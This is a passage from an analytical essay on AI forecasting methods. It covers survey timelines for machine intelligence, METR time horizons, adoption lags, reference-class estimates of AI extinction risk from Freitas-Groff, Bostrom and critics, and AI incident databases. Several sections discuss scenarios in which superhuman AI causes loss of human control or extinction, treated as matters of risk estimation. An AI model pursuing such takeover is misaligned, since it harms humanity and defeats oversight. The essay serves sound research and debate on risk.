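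In principle, the second should come no later than the first, because an occupation is made up of tasks, but the researchers gave very different answers for the two. The table shows the year in which their combined forecasts reach a 50% chance of each.

| Survey taken in | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
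| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 352 respondents to the first survey put full automation of all occupations 122 years away. Between 2016 and 2022, this forecast and the forecast for when machines could do every task moved in opposite directions, so whether researchers had become more optimistic about progress depended on which question they answered.

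AI Impacts collected the answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published the survey in September 2026. The analysis covers 1,580 researchers, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and AI Impacts thinks the survey under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies. It is also unsure why the gap between the two end points is so large, but thinks the definitions and wording may explain part of it.

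The order of the questions may help explain the difference. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, says that the 774 people who answered about full automation first had to consider four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. By the time they reached the main question, they were thinking about separate jobs, including a particularly hard one. Someone answering about high-level machine intelligence could picture a single very capable machine.

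Suppose a forecaster thinks that each of 20 occupations has a 90% chance of being automatable by 2050. If each needs its own invention and the inventions are independent, the chance that all 20 arrive by then is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If one technology would automate all of them, the chance is still 90%. A researcher who thinks job by job may therefore give a much lower chance of automating all 20 than one who imagines a general machine. People also tend to judge an event differently when a question lists its parts, which could widen the gap.

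In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi raises another possibility: respondents expect people to bar AI from at least one job, or expect someone somewhere to keep working. The question is meant to rule this out. It asks respondents to ignore jobs in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", though some may have found that hard to do.

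AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions, with moderate confidence that this is an improvement. Reporting only the earlier date hides how much researchers disagree. But if the two groups had different events in mind, the combined date may describe neither event. Similarly, civil aviation was the closest match for the average AI but not for any particular kind of AI. Publishing the two separate dates alongside the combined one would be safer.

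Some definitions specify whether the achievement has to come from one system. The forecasting website Metaculus has separate questions on "weakly general" AI and general AI, and both require a single unified system, not several programs joined together to pass the tests. The weakly general system has to hold a conversation well enough to pass as human, do well on a common-sense reading test and the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn an old video game from limited play. The general system has to pass a longer and more adversarial conversation test, answer exam questions in many subjects, write working programs and assemble a complicated model car.

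These rules matter to a forecaster who splits AI into kinds, because four specialised programs that each passed one test would not count as success on either question. The model car requirement also ties the date for general AI to progress in robotics, so a system could match people at every kind of office work and still not qualify.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI leaves out most physical work, but it requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments,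 expects it in 2047.

The condition is easy to miss. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%), and that chance would not reach 50% until later.

The 2050 date is also surprising because it is later than the 2042 that researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence, which includes physical tasks and so looks harder to achieve. The two surveys had different participants and wording, and one was more than a year older. Differences of a few years between surveys are therefore weak evidence about how much changing the definition matters. The 56-year gap is better evidence because both dates come from the same survey.

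### Rates of progress

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures progress with the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The horizon measures difficulty, so a system with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

METR first measured time horizons on software and research tasks and found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, uses nine existing benchmarks to check whether other domains follow the same trend. Its model of success, leaving out a correction for lucky guesses, is

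chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(β · log₂(t/h)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person and h is the horizon. When the two are equal, the AI has a 50% chance of success. The slope β measures how much harder tasks become for the AI as they get longer. On METR's software tasks it averages about 0.6, so a task twice as long as the horizon has a 35% chance of success.

METR estimated both the horizon h and β where scores were available for individual tasks or levels of difficulty. Many benchmarks have only a published overall score, which is not enough to find two unknowns, so METR assumed that β was 0.6 and looked for the h that would produce that score.

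Self-driving needed a different method. METR took the average distance Tesla drivers reported between failures, meaning moments when the software stopped driving or the driver took over, and converted it to time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If failures are equally likely at any moment, the 50% horizon is the average time between them multiplied by ln 2, or 0.69. A car that averages an hour between failures has a horizon of about 42 minutes.

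METR found that time horizons grew exponentially or faster in every domain it examined, but they differed in length and growth rate. For science questions, mathematics contests and software, horizons ranged from 50 to over 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. For using a computer through its screen or web pages, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar pace. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving doubled only about every 20 months.

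A large difference in level can mean a fairly small difference in dates. With a doubling time of four months, a fifty-fold gap takes a little under two years to close, which fits METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. A difference in growth rate shifts the dates much more, because it compounds.

A forecaster who wants a single rate for AI also has to decide how to average across domains. Suppose the doubling time is 4 months for software and 20 months for driving.

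| Trend | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 4 months | 32,768-fold |
| Driving alone | 20 months | 8-fold |
| Mean of the two doubling times | 12 months | 32-fold |
| Mean of the two rates (doublings per year) | 6.7 months | 512-fold |

Both averages are calculated correctly, but the predictions based on them differ by a factor of 16. Neither prediction is close to what would happen in software or driving if that field's own trend continued.

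METR warns that the results for any single benchmark are fairly noisy. Many of the human times are estimates. For one set of programming problems, the estimates are based on how long a researcher preparing for job interviews took to solve similar problems. Some horizons are extrapolations because they are longer than the longest tasks in the benchmark. The Tesla figures could overstate the software's ability if people switch it on only in conditions they know it can handle. They are also a poor guide to the best self-driving cars, since METR thinks the rival company Waymo is probably far ahead.

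The choice of domains could also bias the overall picture. Benchmarks tend to contain tasks that are cheap to run and easy to score, which are also the easiest to train an AI on. Researchers may also prefer to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these tests mostly leave out.

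Even within a narrow domain, progress may differ greatly from task to task. METR notes that computers surpassed the best people at chess in 1997, at Go only in 2016, and at poker a little later. A forecaster in 1998 who treated "games" as one case would have called the problem solved almost two decades too early.

Some tasks do not have a useful time horizon. METR found that the length of a video barely affected whether an AI could answer questions about it, so METR left video out of the main comparison. Time horizons are a poor fit for recommender systems for a similar reason, because choosing someone's next video doesn't get harder when it takes a person longer. Self-driving is perhaps the closest of METR's domains to autonomous weapons, since both involve moving through the physical world, but avoiding collisions is a different task from attacking a target. Most of the results are about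 language models, and it would be a mistake to apply their rate of progress to other kinds of AI.

### Later measurements

In January 2026 METR expanded its main set of software and research tasks from 170 to 228, and the trend changed even though the tasks covered the same domain.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
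| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 109 days means roughly tenfold growth in a year, while 89 days means about seventeenfold. The trend became steeper because estimates for two older versions of the language model GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. The two columns also cover somewhat different sets of models, so the tasks may not explain the whole change. Since 2019, the doubling time was still about seven months overall, though that comparison used the old estimates for the earliest models.

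These figures are already somewhat out of date. METR corrected a mistake in March 2026 that had affected its measurements, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results. In May it added a warning that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Long tasks are hard to calibrate, and in the January version METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more.

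On the same page, METR cautions against reading the horizon as a measure of AI in general. The tasks have clear instructions and a computer can score the results, while most jobs are messier and involve other people. The human completion times come from skilled people who are new to the project, so someone who already knew it would probably be faster. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

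Forecasts for one kind of work can therefore be much earlier than forecasts for AGI without contradicting them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, compared with seconds in 2023. It cites tentative extrapolations that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. This is 22 years before the median date from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, but a system could do such projects well before it outperformed top professionals in every office job.

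The two forecasts are harder to reconcile if automated research would quickly improve AI at everything else, because the date for one narrow skill would then largely determine the date for the rest. Someone who thinks progress in each domain needs its own data, equipment or practice would expect a longer delay between the two dates. The paper treats fast automation of AI research as a serious possibility, but it also reports that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete, so progress is uneven even within this field.

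### Adoption lags

A machine may be able to do a job years before most employers use it. The length of this delay depends on what the forecaster counts as the invention. "How People Use ChatGPT" (Chatterji et al.) found that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025.

| Starting point | Time to reach 10% of adults |
|---|---|
| The Dartmouth project, 1956 | 69 years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 13 years |
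| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Under 3 years |

AI looks like one of the slower technologies in history in the first row and one of the fastest in the last. Both counts are accurate, but the long one includes decades when researchers had no comparable product to sell, and the short one leaves out the research that made the product possible.

Comparisons with older technologies go wrong when the years are counted from a different stage for each technology. Electric motors supplied about half the mechanical power in American factories by around 1920, roughly 90 years after Michael Faraday built the first electric generator but only about 40 years after the first public power stations opened. A forecaster estimating when AI will be equally common at work could add 90 years to 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, and get 2046, or add 40 years to 2022, the year ChatGPT was released,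 and get 2062. Mixing the stages would give 1996 (1956 plus 40) or 2112 (2022 plus 90).

The two consistent answers are still 16 years apart, and AI may not spread at the speed of electricity by either count. Factories had to replace machinery and rearrange their buildings to make good use of electric motors. A firm can start using a language model on computers it already owns, though reorganising work around it may take much longer.

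Treating all AI as one technology can also make the estimated date of adoption earlier. Recommender systems had reached most social media users well before ChatGPT existed, so if any kind of AI counts, widespread adoption dates from the spread of recommenders, and the later arrival of language models barely changes the estimate. When each kind is counted separately, recommenders are near saturation, language models are spreading quickly and superintelligence has no adoption record.

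Specific forecasts avoid much of this confusion. Portfolio reports that experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect generative AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States by 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10%. These forecasts specify the kind of AI, the place and the measure of use, so people can check them in 2030 without first agreeing on when AI began.

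## How the choice of unit changes catastrophe rates drawn from past inventions

Forecasters also use past technologies to estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Human extinction is the hardest to forecast this way because it has never happened, so a similarity-weighted average of past outcomes would put its chance at zero. A forecaster who finds that too low has to decide how much a long run of inventions that didn't cause extinction should lower the estimate, and the length of that run depends on what counts as one invention.

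Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to estimate the risk from superhuman AGI in this way, which as far as he knew nobody had done before. He wanted a prior, a starting probability that people can raise or lower in response to specific arguments. He collected several sets of past events that the arrival of superhuman AGI could plausibly belong to, and measured how often those events ended in extinction or something comparable. These are his main results for the first fifty years.

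| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species facing a newly arrived, more capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that might have seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with a serious defect | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

He also tried the harm record of existing AI systems, which he considers uninformative about extinction.

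He puts the overall prior for extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. His averages run from about 0.03%, a geometric mean, to 4%, an ordinary weighted mean. The geometric mean multiplies the odds together and takes a root, so a few tiny estimates lower it a lot. He separately estimates that superhuman AGI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to people. That would not necessarily be a disaster, since people might still direct how the AGI used them.

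Freitas-Groff calls the study a rough, non-academic exercise, warns that it needed many subjective judgements, and asks readers not to treat the numbers as final. The study won a second prize in a contest for essays that might change Open Philanthropy's views on AI. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 entries and notes that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning ones.

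### Where 4.5% and 0.5% come from

The unit of analysis matters most visibly for inventions. Freitas-Groff went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked those for which he could tell a story about how they might risk an extinction-scale catastrophe. He estimates a 0.5% chance of extinction within ten years of a new threatening invention when he counts each invention as a case. The estimate rises to 4.5%, more than eight times as high, when he groups the inventions into fairly distinct categories and counts each category once.

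Both figures come from the same formula:

P = 1 / (2 + 2n)

If none of n past cases caused extinction, the estimated rate of extinction per case is 1/(2 + 2n). This formula follows from the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption about an event whose rate is unknown. In effect, the forecaster begins as if they had already seen half an extinction and half a survival. Adding n real survivals gives half an extinction in n + 1 cases, and 0.5/(n + 1) equals 1/(2 + 2n).

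The estimates imply about 10 categories and 91 inventions, because 1/22 is 4.5% and 1/184 is 0.54%. His upper limits fit the same counts. For each way of counting, he works out how high the extinction rate would have to be for such a clean record to have only a 1% chance of occurring:

upper limit = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

The same history gives an upper bound on the catastrophe rate of 37% when it is counted as 10 categories and 4.9% when it is counted as 91 inventions. A forecaster who counts categories therefore cannot confidently rule out a rate of one in three, while one who counts inventions can rule out anything much above one in twenty.

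Freitas-Groff's third estimate is 5.9%. He found what share of a list of emerging technologies had plausible claims of extinction risk, and used it to estimate that he would have found about 7.5 past technologies threatening. His weighted mean of the three estimates is 3.6%, close to their unweighted mean. Two of the three rest on ten cases or fewer, so the mean mostly reflects the broader units.

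The prior also affects the estimates, since the record contains no extinctions to outweigh it. Laplace's rule, which Davidson rejected for AGI timelines, starts from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. It would give 8.3% for the categories and 1.1% for the inventions. Switching priors roughly doubles both estimates, but switching units changes them much more.

The fifty-year estimates, 5.0% by category and 0.6% by invention, are slightly higher than the ten-year estimates only because they are based on fewer cases. They cover 9 categories and 81 inventions, presumably because the newest inventions have not been around for fifty years. The formula contains no measure of time, so the increase does not show that danger grows with time.

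Freitas-Groff thinks all these estimates are probably too high, because they start from a 50% chance of extinction and leave out everything else people know, including that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. He suggests treating them as something like an upper bound.

These rates could also be too low, because people can only look back on a record without extinctions. An extinction would have left nobody to compile the record. Freitas-Groff raises this problem for natural threats such as asteroids, and it also applies to inventions. A run of 91 survivals is weaker evidence of safety if every possible observer would have seen an unbroken run.

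### Counting AI in the same units

The gap between 4.5% and 0.5% comes from dividing past technology more finely without dividing AI to match, not from a disagreement about how dangerous inventions are. When Freitas-Groff counts categories, he compares AI, as one new category, with 10 old ones. When he counts inventions instead, he divides the past about nine times more finely but still counts AI as one new case.

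A forecaster can match the grain by also dividing AI. Suppose AI counts as m new cases. The chance that at least one of them causes extinction is

P = 1 − ∏ (n + ½ + i) / (n + 1 + i), for i from 0 to m − 1

The symbol ∏ means the product of the fractions. Each fraction is the chance that the next case is harmless, given that all the earlier ones were. With 91 past inventions, the first AI case has a 91.5/92 chance of being harmless. If it is, the record grows to 92 harmless cases, so the next one has a slightly better chance, 92.5/93.

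| Past record | AI as 1 case | AI as 4 cases | AI as 9 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 inventions | 0.5% | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| 10 categories | 4.5% | 15% | 27% |

The average category contains about nine inventions (91 divided by 10). If AI is a typical category, it should count as nine inventions in the finer table. The estimate is then 4.6%, almost the same as the 4.5% for AI as one new category compared with ten past ones. Nearly all of the eightfold gap disappears when AI and past technologies are counted at the same level of detail.

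The match is not a coincidence. The formula is very close to

P ≈ 1 − √(n / (n + m))

which depends only on how many new cases there are in proportion to the old ones. Nine new cases after 91 is nearly the same proportion as one after 10. A forecaster who split every past invention and every part of AI into ten pieces would get about the same answer again.

In the opposite mismatch, at the bottom right of the table, someone who groups all past inventions into broad categories but counts nine separate AI inventions would estimate a 27% chance of extinction. The table's estimates range from 0.5% to 27%, though they all come from the same historical record, which contains no extinctions.

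The right figure depends on whether the AI in question is more like a category of technology or a single invention. AI as a whole is a body of technologies, like electronics, so the matching estimate is 4.5%. The 0.5% estimate fits a single new kind of AI, which is more like one entry in the timeline of inventions. Critics who apply the lower figure to AI as a whole are comparing aField with individual inventions.

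Categories also differ in size, and nobody knows how many threatening inventions AI will produce. If it produced 30, the estimate based on 91 past inventions would be 13%. The two estimates also cover somewhat different periods. The 4.6% covers the ten years after each of the nine inventions, which could arrive over several decades. The 4.5% covers the ten years after a category arrives, and categories seldom have a clear start date.

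Applying the 2.1% figure for four cases to the four kinds of AI requires two corrections. Freitas-Groff included only inventions for which he could imagine a route to extinction. The same rule should apply to AI, and it would probably exclude recommender systems. The forecaster also has to leave out kinds of AI whose first ten years are over. Recommender systems and automatic air-defence systems both date from the twentieth century, so they belong in the past record, if anywhere. Moving both there leaves language models and superintelligence as two new cases after 93 old ones, and the estimate falls to 1.1%.

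### If only superintelligence could cause extinction

The matched formula assumes that every case has the same unknown extinction rate, so a harmless invention lowers the estimate for the next one, and adding a row for AI always raises the total. The assumption is convenient but doubtful for the four kinds.

If only superintelligence could cause extinction, counting recommenders, autonomous weapons and language models as separate cases would inflate the estimate, because they would add no danger. A forecaster with 91 past inventions should then return to counting one new case, which gives an estimate of 0.5%, however finely other people divide AI.

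But the same reasoning makes 0.5% hard to defend. If the kinds of AI can have different extinction rates, so can past inventions, and many of the 91 may never have been able to end humanity. Humanity's survival of those inventions would then be irrelevant to the risk from a technology that could. If only two of the 91 were comparable, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, the formula gives 1/6, or 17%. If none were, it gives 50%, which is its starting assumption.

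None of these is a good estimate of the risk from superintelligence. The 50% estimate, which uses no comparable cases, reflects only the Jeffreys prior and contains no information about AI. The low figure depends on treating dozens of very different inventions as informative trials. A forecaster who thinks superintelligence is unlike anything before it can't also be much reassured that older technologies were harmless.

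Superintelligence might also count as many cases, since many companies could build their own versions and each could run many copies. Freitas-Groff found that his estimate of extinction risk rose by a factor of ten to a hundred when he treated each AI company, patent or publication as an additional system with its own constant risk, rather than treating the development of superhuman AI as a single event. He assumed that the systems' risks were independent, which he admits is unrealistic. If the systems shared the same flaws, their risks would be correlated and each extra system would add less risk.

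### Megafauna, great apes and primates

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to a different comparison, between superhuman AGI and the arrival of a species much more intelligent than those around it. Many arguments about AI risk already use this comparison informally. One such argument is that humans decide the fate of gorillas because humans are more intelligent, so a more intelligent machine might decide the fate of humans.

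About 50% of megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) went extinct after humans reached the places where they lived. But humans are only one intelligent species, and Freitas-Groff knows of no other whose arrival caused widespread extinctions. He therefore also calculates the average effect of an intelligent species by dividing the human figure by the number of intelligent species alive today, which is 8 if the category is great apes, including humans, and about 450 if it is all primates.

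He does the same for genera, the groups into which biologists sort closely related species. Humans are the only living species in their genus. Great apes have 4 living genera and primates 72, so the divisors are smaller than for species.

| Outcome | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species lost | 50% | 6.3% (÷ 8) | 0.11% (÷ 450) |
| Megafauna genera lost | 67% | 17% (÷ 4) | 0.93% (÷ 72) |
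| Mammal species projected to be lost within 100 years, by species of newcomer | 15.9% | 2.0% (÷ 8) | 0.04% (÷ 450) |
| The same loss, by genus of newcomer | 15.9% | 4.0% (÷ 4) | 0.22% (÷ 72) |

The last two rows show the effect of the unit alone, because the number of lost mammals stays the same. Classifying the intelligent newcomers by genus instead of species doubles the estimate for great apes and multiplies it by more than six for primates. The size of the increase depends on how many species biologists have placed in each genus, which has nothing to do with AI.

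The megafauna rows also differ in whether they count species or genera. A genus disappears only when all its species do, yet a larger share of genera than of species was lost. This can happen if genera with few species suffered most. It isn't obvious which unit is right for the comparison with humans, since *Homo sapiens* is both a species and the only surviving member of its genus.

Dividing by 8 or 450 gives the rate for a randomly chosen ape or primate. Like the average AI in the earlier example, this rate may not describe any actual member of the group. Humans caused enormous losses and gorillas caused none, so 6.3% doesn't match the record of either species. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. This suggests that some threshold of ability matters. If so, the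 average over primates is misleadingly low for a system that has passed it.

Freitas-Groff thinks humans may be a special case because there are no other destructive species. But he thinks humans are probably also the most intelligent species, so AI could be a greater threat to humans than humans were to other animals. Overall, he thinks his species estimates may be somewhat too low, though he notes that people, unlike mammoths, might get to design the thing that threatens them.

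The human record could also be divided into several cases. Humans evolved in Africa and spread to other continents at different times. By Freitas-Groff's figures, they wiped out 62–80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. He suggests the contrast is a historical analogy for fears about AI whose abilities grow very quickly. A forecaster who treats each continent as a case can compare a few observations and ask what made some arrivals worse. Treating humanity as a single case leaves these differences out of the 50% figure.

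The comparison also depends on the unit of time. The megafauna died out over thousands of years, with almost no extinctions in the first ten. If AI acts at the speed of a biological species, its ten-year risk by this comparison is close to zero. But a computer might do far more thinking in a decade than early humans did, so he also measures time in computations. He estimates a 24.7% chance that, within ten years of superhuman AI, available computing will have grown by at least as much as all the computations human brains had performed by the time of the megafauna extinctions. Multiplying this by the 50% loss of species gives a ten-year risk of 12%. He gives calendar time and computing time equal weight.

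His other extinction threats involve a similar choice between a rate per event and a rate per year. By his calculation, a biological attack in wartime has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of killing everyone. He counts six such attacks in two hundred years, so the annual chance is about 1 in 380,000. Both figures describe the same danger, but only the annual one accounts for how rarely such attacks occur. For AGI, the figure per event is appropriate if most of the risk comes at the moment of invention, and the annual figure is better if the risk continues for as long as the technology exists.

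### Draws from Bostrom's urn

A well-known metaphor for dangerous inventions has the same counting problem. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) pictures human creativity as drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. White balls are beneficial, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back after drawing it. They have not drawn a black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

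Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. He acknowledges that the metaphor has important limitations, and he does not use it to calculate a probability. Anyone who does has to know how many balls people have already drawn.

Bostrom writes that "with each act of invention, we reach into the urn anew", but acts of invention have no natural boundaries. The atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile could count as three draws or one. He uses "technology" in its broadest sense, which includes ideologies, institutional designs and ways of organising people, so the number of past draws could be enormous.

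Dividing inventions into more units makes each unit look safer, because more of them have been harmless, but it also increases the number of units to expect in the future. Over the next century, these effects nearly cancel for all inventions together, as they did when AI and past inventions were divided equally finely. They don't cancel when someone divides past inventions finely but counts all of AI as one unit.

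Whether a past invention counts as a catastrophe also depends on whether humanity is treated as one civilisation or many. Bostrom knows of no human civilisation destroyed by its own inventions, though he mentions local populations that may have brought about their own collapse. But several civilisations were destroyed by inventions made elsewhere. He suggests that the European inventions that made ocean crossings and conquest possible could count as a black ball, his term for a civilisation-destroying technology, for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. Ocean-going ships are therefore a catastrophe if each civilisation is counted separately, but not if humanity is counted as a whole.

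Changing this one outcome would triple the estimates drawn from past inventions. With one catastrophe in the record, the Jeffreys formula becomes 1.5/(n + 1). The estimate by category rises from 4.5% to 14%, and the estimate by invention from 0.5% to 1.6%. These estimates might be more relevant to people who worry about one country using AI to harm another, but they would no longer be estimates of human extinction.

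Bostrom's threshold is also lower than extinction. He counts a civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies, or if global economic output falls by more than half for over a decade. A forecaster would need to recheck the record of past inventions before applying Freitas-Groff's rates to this outcome, since an invention that could never kill everyone might still kill 15% of people.

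A list of survivals also doesn't show how close some of them were. Making a nuclear weapon requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery, and thinks that its cities would not have lasted long. In 1933, nobody knew whether nuclear weapons would be that easy to make. He also cites a study of near misses that puts the chance of the United States and the Soviet Union having avoided nuclear war below 50%, although other scholars think the danger was always very low. Freitas-Groff's tally counts nuclear weapons as harmless, just like an invention that never came close to causing a disaster.

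### Whether any reference class fits

Narayanan and Kapoor object to drawing catastrophe rates for AI from past inventions at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that extinction caused by AI has no reference class because it is unlike any past event. They accept that this is "a matter of degree, not kind", since no event has a perfectly correct class.

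They rank events by how closely the process behind a new case resembles the process behind past ones. Coin tosses repeat almost the same process every time. Car accidents vary more, but choosing a different set of drivers for comparison might change an insurer's estimate by only about 20%. Political upheavals have less in common with one another, and extinction from AI resembles past events even less. They reject comparisons with animal extinctions, past economic transformations and accidents that killed many people, because none of these bears on whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

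They contrast AI with asteroids, for which they think a probability can be estimated. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones, because the same physics applies to both. No similar rule connects the harm done by one invention with the harm done by the next.

This is a strong criticism of any precise figure, but it is less decisive against Freitas-Groff's estimates as a whole. His ten-year figures start at invention, so they don't depend on knowing whether anyone will build superhuman AGI. They do depend on a guess about loss of control, and his record of inventions is weak evidence for that guess because few or none of them could pursue goals of their own. The species comparison includes that feature, but it compares software with animals.

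Freitas-Groff answers a version of what forecasters call the "reference-class tennis" objection, that each side keeps choosing the class that suits its view. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of estimates helps to show what range is reasonable. Comparing many classes also shows which assumptions a forecaster needs to reach a very high or very low number. In his collection, only the loss of megafauna supports an extinction risk well above 50%. Product defects reach 58.5%, but that figure is the share of car models recalled within fifty years of production, a far less severe outcome than extinction.

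He also responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who complains that people appeal to the outside view to shut down an argument. Freitas-Groff agrees that a reference class should start a discussion, not end it. His study is best used to start one. Someone who claims a 60% chance of extinction can now say they think AI resembles humans reaching Australia, and other people can argue about that comparison.

Using many classes doesn't remove the choice of unit, because someone still has to decide what to count within each class. The estimates in his collection also differ so much that their range is only a modest guide. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about expert opinion, citing a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two medians differ by a factor of about eight, roughly the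 same as the difference between counting inventions and counting categories.

The practical disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as academic work, but they think governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of numbers that nobody can justify. They put the burden on people who want restrictions, because restrictions limit other people's freedom. Someone who worries more about irreversible harm might put it on the developers instead. If no reference class is suitable, neither side can use the harmless record of earlier inventions as evidence, including people who cite it to argue that AI will be safe.

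## What the harm records of existing AI systems show, kind by kind

A forecaster who distrusts comparisons with past inventions can look instead at the harm AI has already done. That requires a rate, the number of harms divided by the number of exposures, or occasions on which harm could have happened. Aviation's agreed measure of exposure is the passenger mile, and deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the editors of the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms involving AI. AI has no agreed equivalent, and the choice of unit of analysis affects the counts of both harms and exposures.

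### Companies, patents and publications

In 2023 Freitas-Groff used the database to estimate how often AI systems have critical incidents. A critical incident kills many people or seriously disrupts political, financial or other interests on a national or global scale, or nearly does either. He could not settle what counts as one major AI system, so he tried counting companies, patents and publications. The counts in the third column below follow from his percentages.

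| Unit | Share with a critical incident | Implied count | Chance of at least one if history ran again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major AI companies | 11% | 1 of 9 | 65% |
| All AI companies since 1982 | 0.03% | About 5 of 14,500 | 99.3% |

A major company looks more than 300 times as likely to have a critical incident as a company picked at random. Major companies have more products, more users and more journalists watching them, and many of the 14,500 companies probably never sold anything that could disrupt a country. Neither figure measures exposure, because a company with a billion users counts the same as a start-up with none.

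The last column reverses the order. It uses the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the share of companies with an incident and N is the number of companies, and assumes companies' incidents are independent. Multiplying the small rate of 0.03% by the large number of companies gives an expected five companies with an incident, compared with one among the major companies. A forecaster who quotes the rate without counting the companies will badly underestimate the total.

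Patents and publications are worse measures of exposure because many never lead to a product. Freitas-Groff gives annual rates of 4.0% per patent and 1.6% per publication, which can't be right as printed. Even the shortest patent list described earlier, with 67,187 patents, would imply about 2,700 critical incidents, yet he found at most a few dozen incidents of any severity in which AI killed people. The figures make more sense as rates per thousand patents or publications.

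He also tried to extrapolate from the recorded deaths to estimate the chance that a critical incident would kill everyone. His estimates ranged from zero to about 1 in 76,000, depending on the curve he fitted, and none of the curves passed a test of fit.

### How the databases define an incident

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Several news reports about one event count as one incident, and a later lawsuit over the event does not add another. A dangerously behaving robot counts as a near harm if a bystander cuts its power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

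The OECD's monitor has a broader scope. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* distinguishes incidents, in which AI leads to actual harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. Language models sort the news into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and the OECD does not independently check the articles.

Both databases can list the same event more than once. The AI Incident Database's editors may record a disinformation campaign as one incident and a notable episode within it as another, so adding up the entries counts that episode twice. The OECD's system collects articles for four days after an event and is likely to record later coverage as a new event.

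The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026. Eight of its 17 newest entries then were hazards, and most of those were warnings or proposals, such as a United Nations official's call for regulation. Two separate entries, both dated 12 September, covered the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI agreeing that AI development should slow down. The total therefore includes expressions of concern about AI.

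Published breakdowns of AI incidents don't sort them by the four kinds of AI. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes, mostly types of harm, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. MIT classifies reported incidents by the system's main purpose, and the largest group is making deepfake videos of real people. None of the four kinds covers that purpose, so a forecaster who relied on them would leave out the most commonly reported purpose.

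### What a rising total measures

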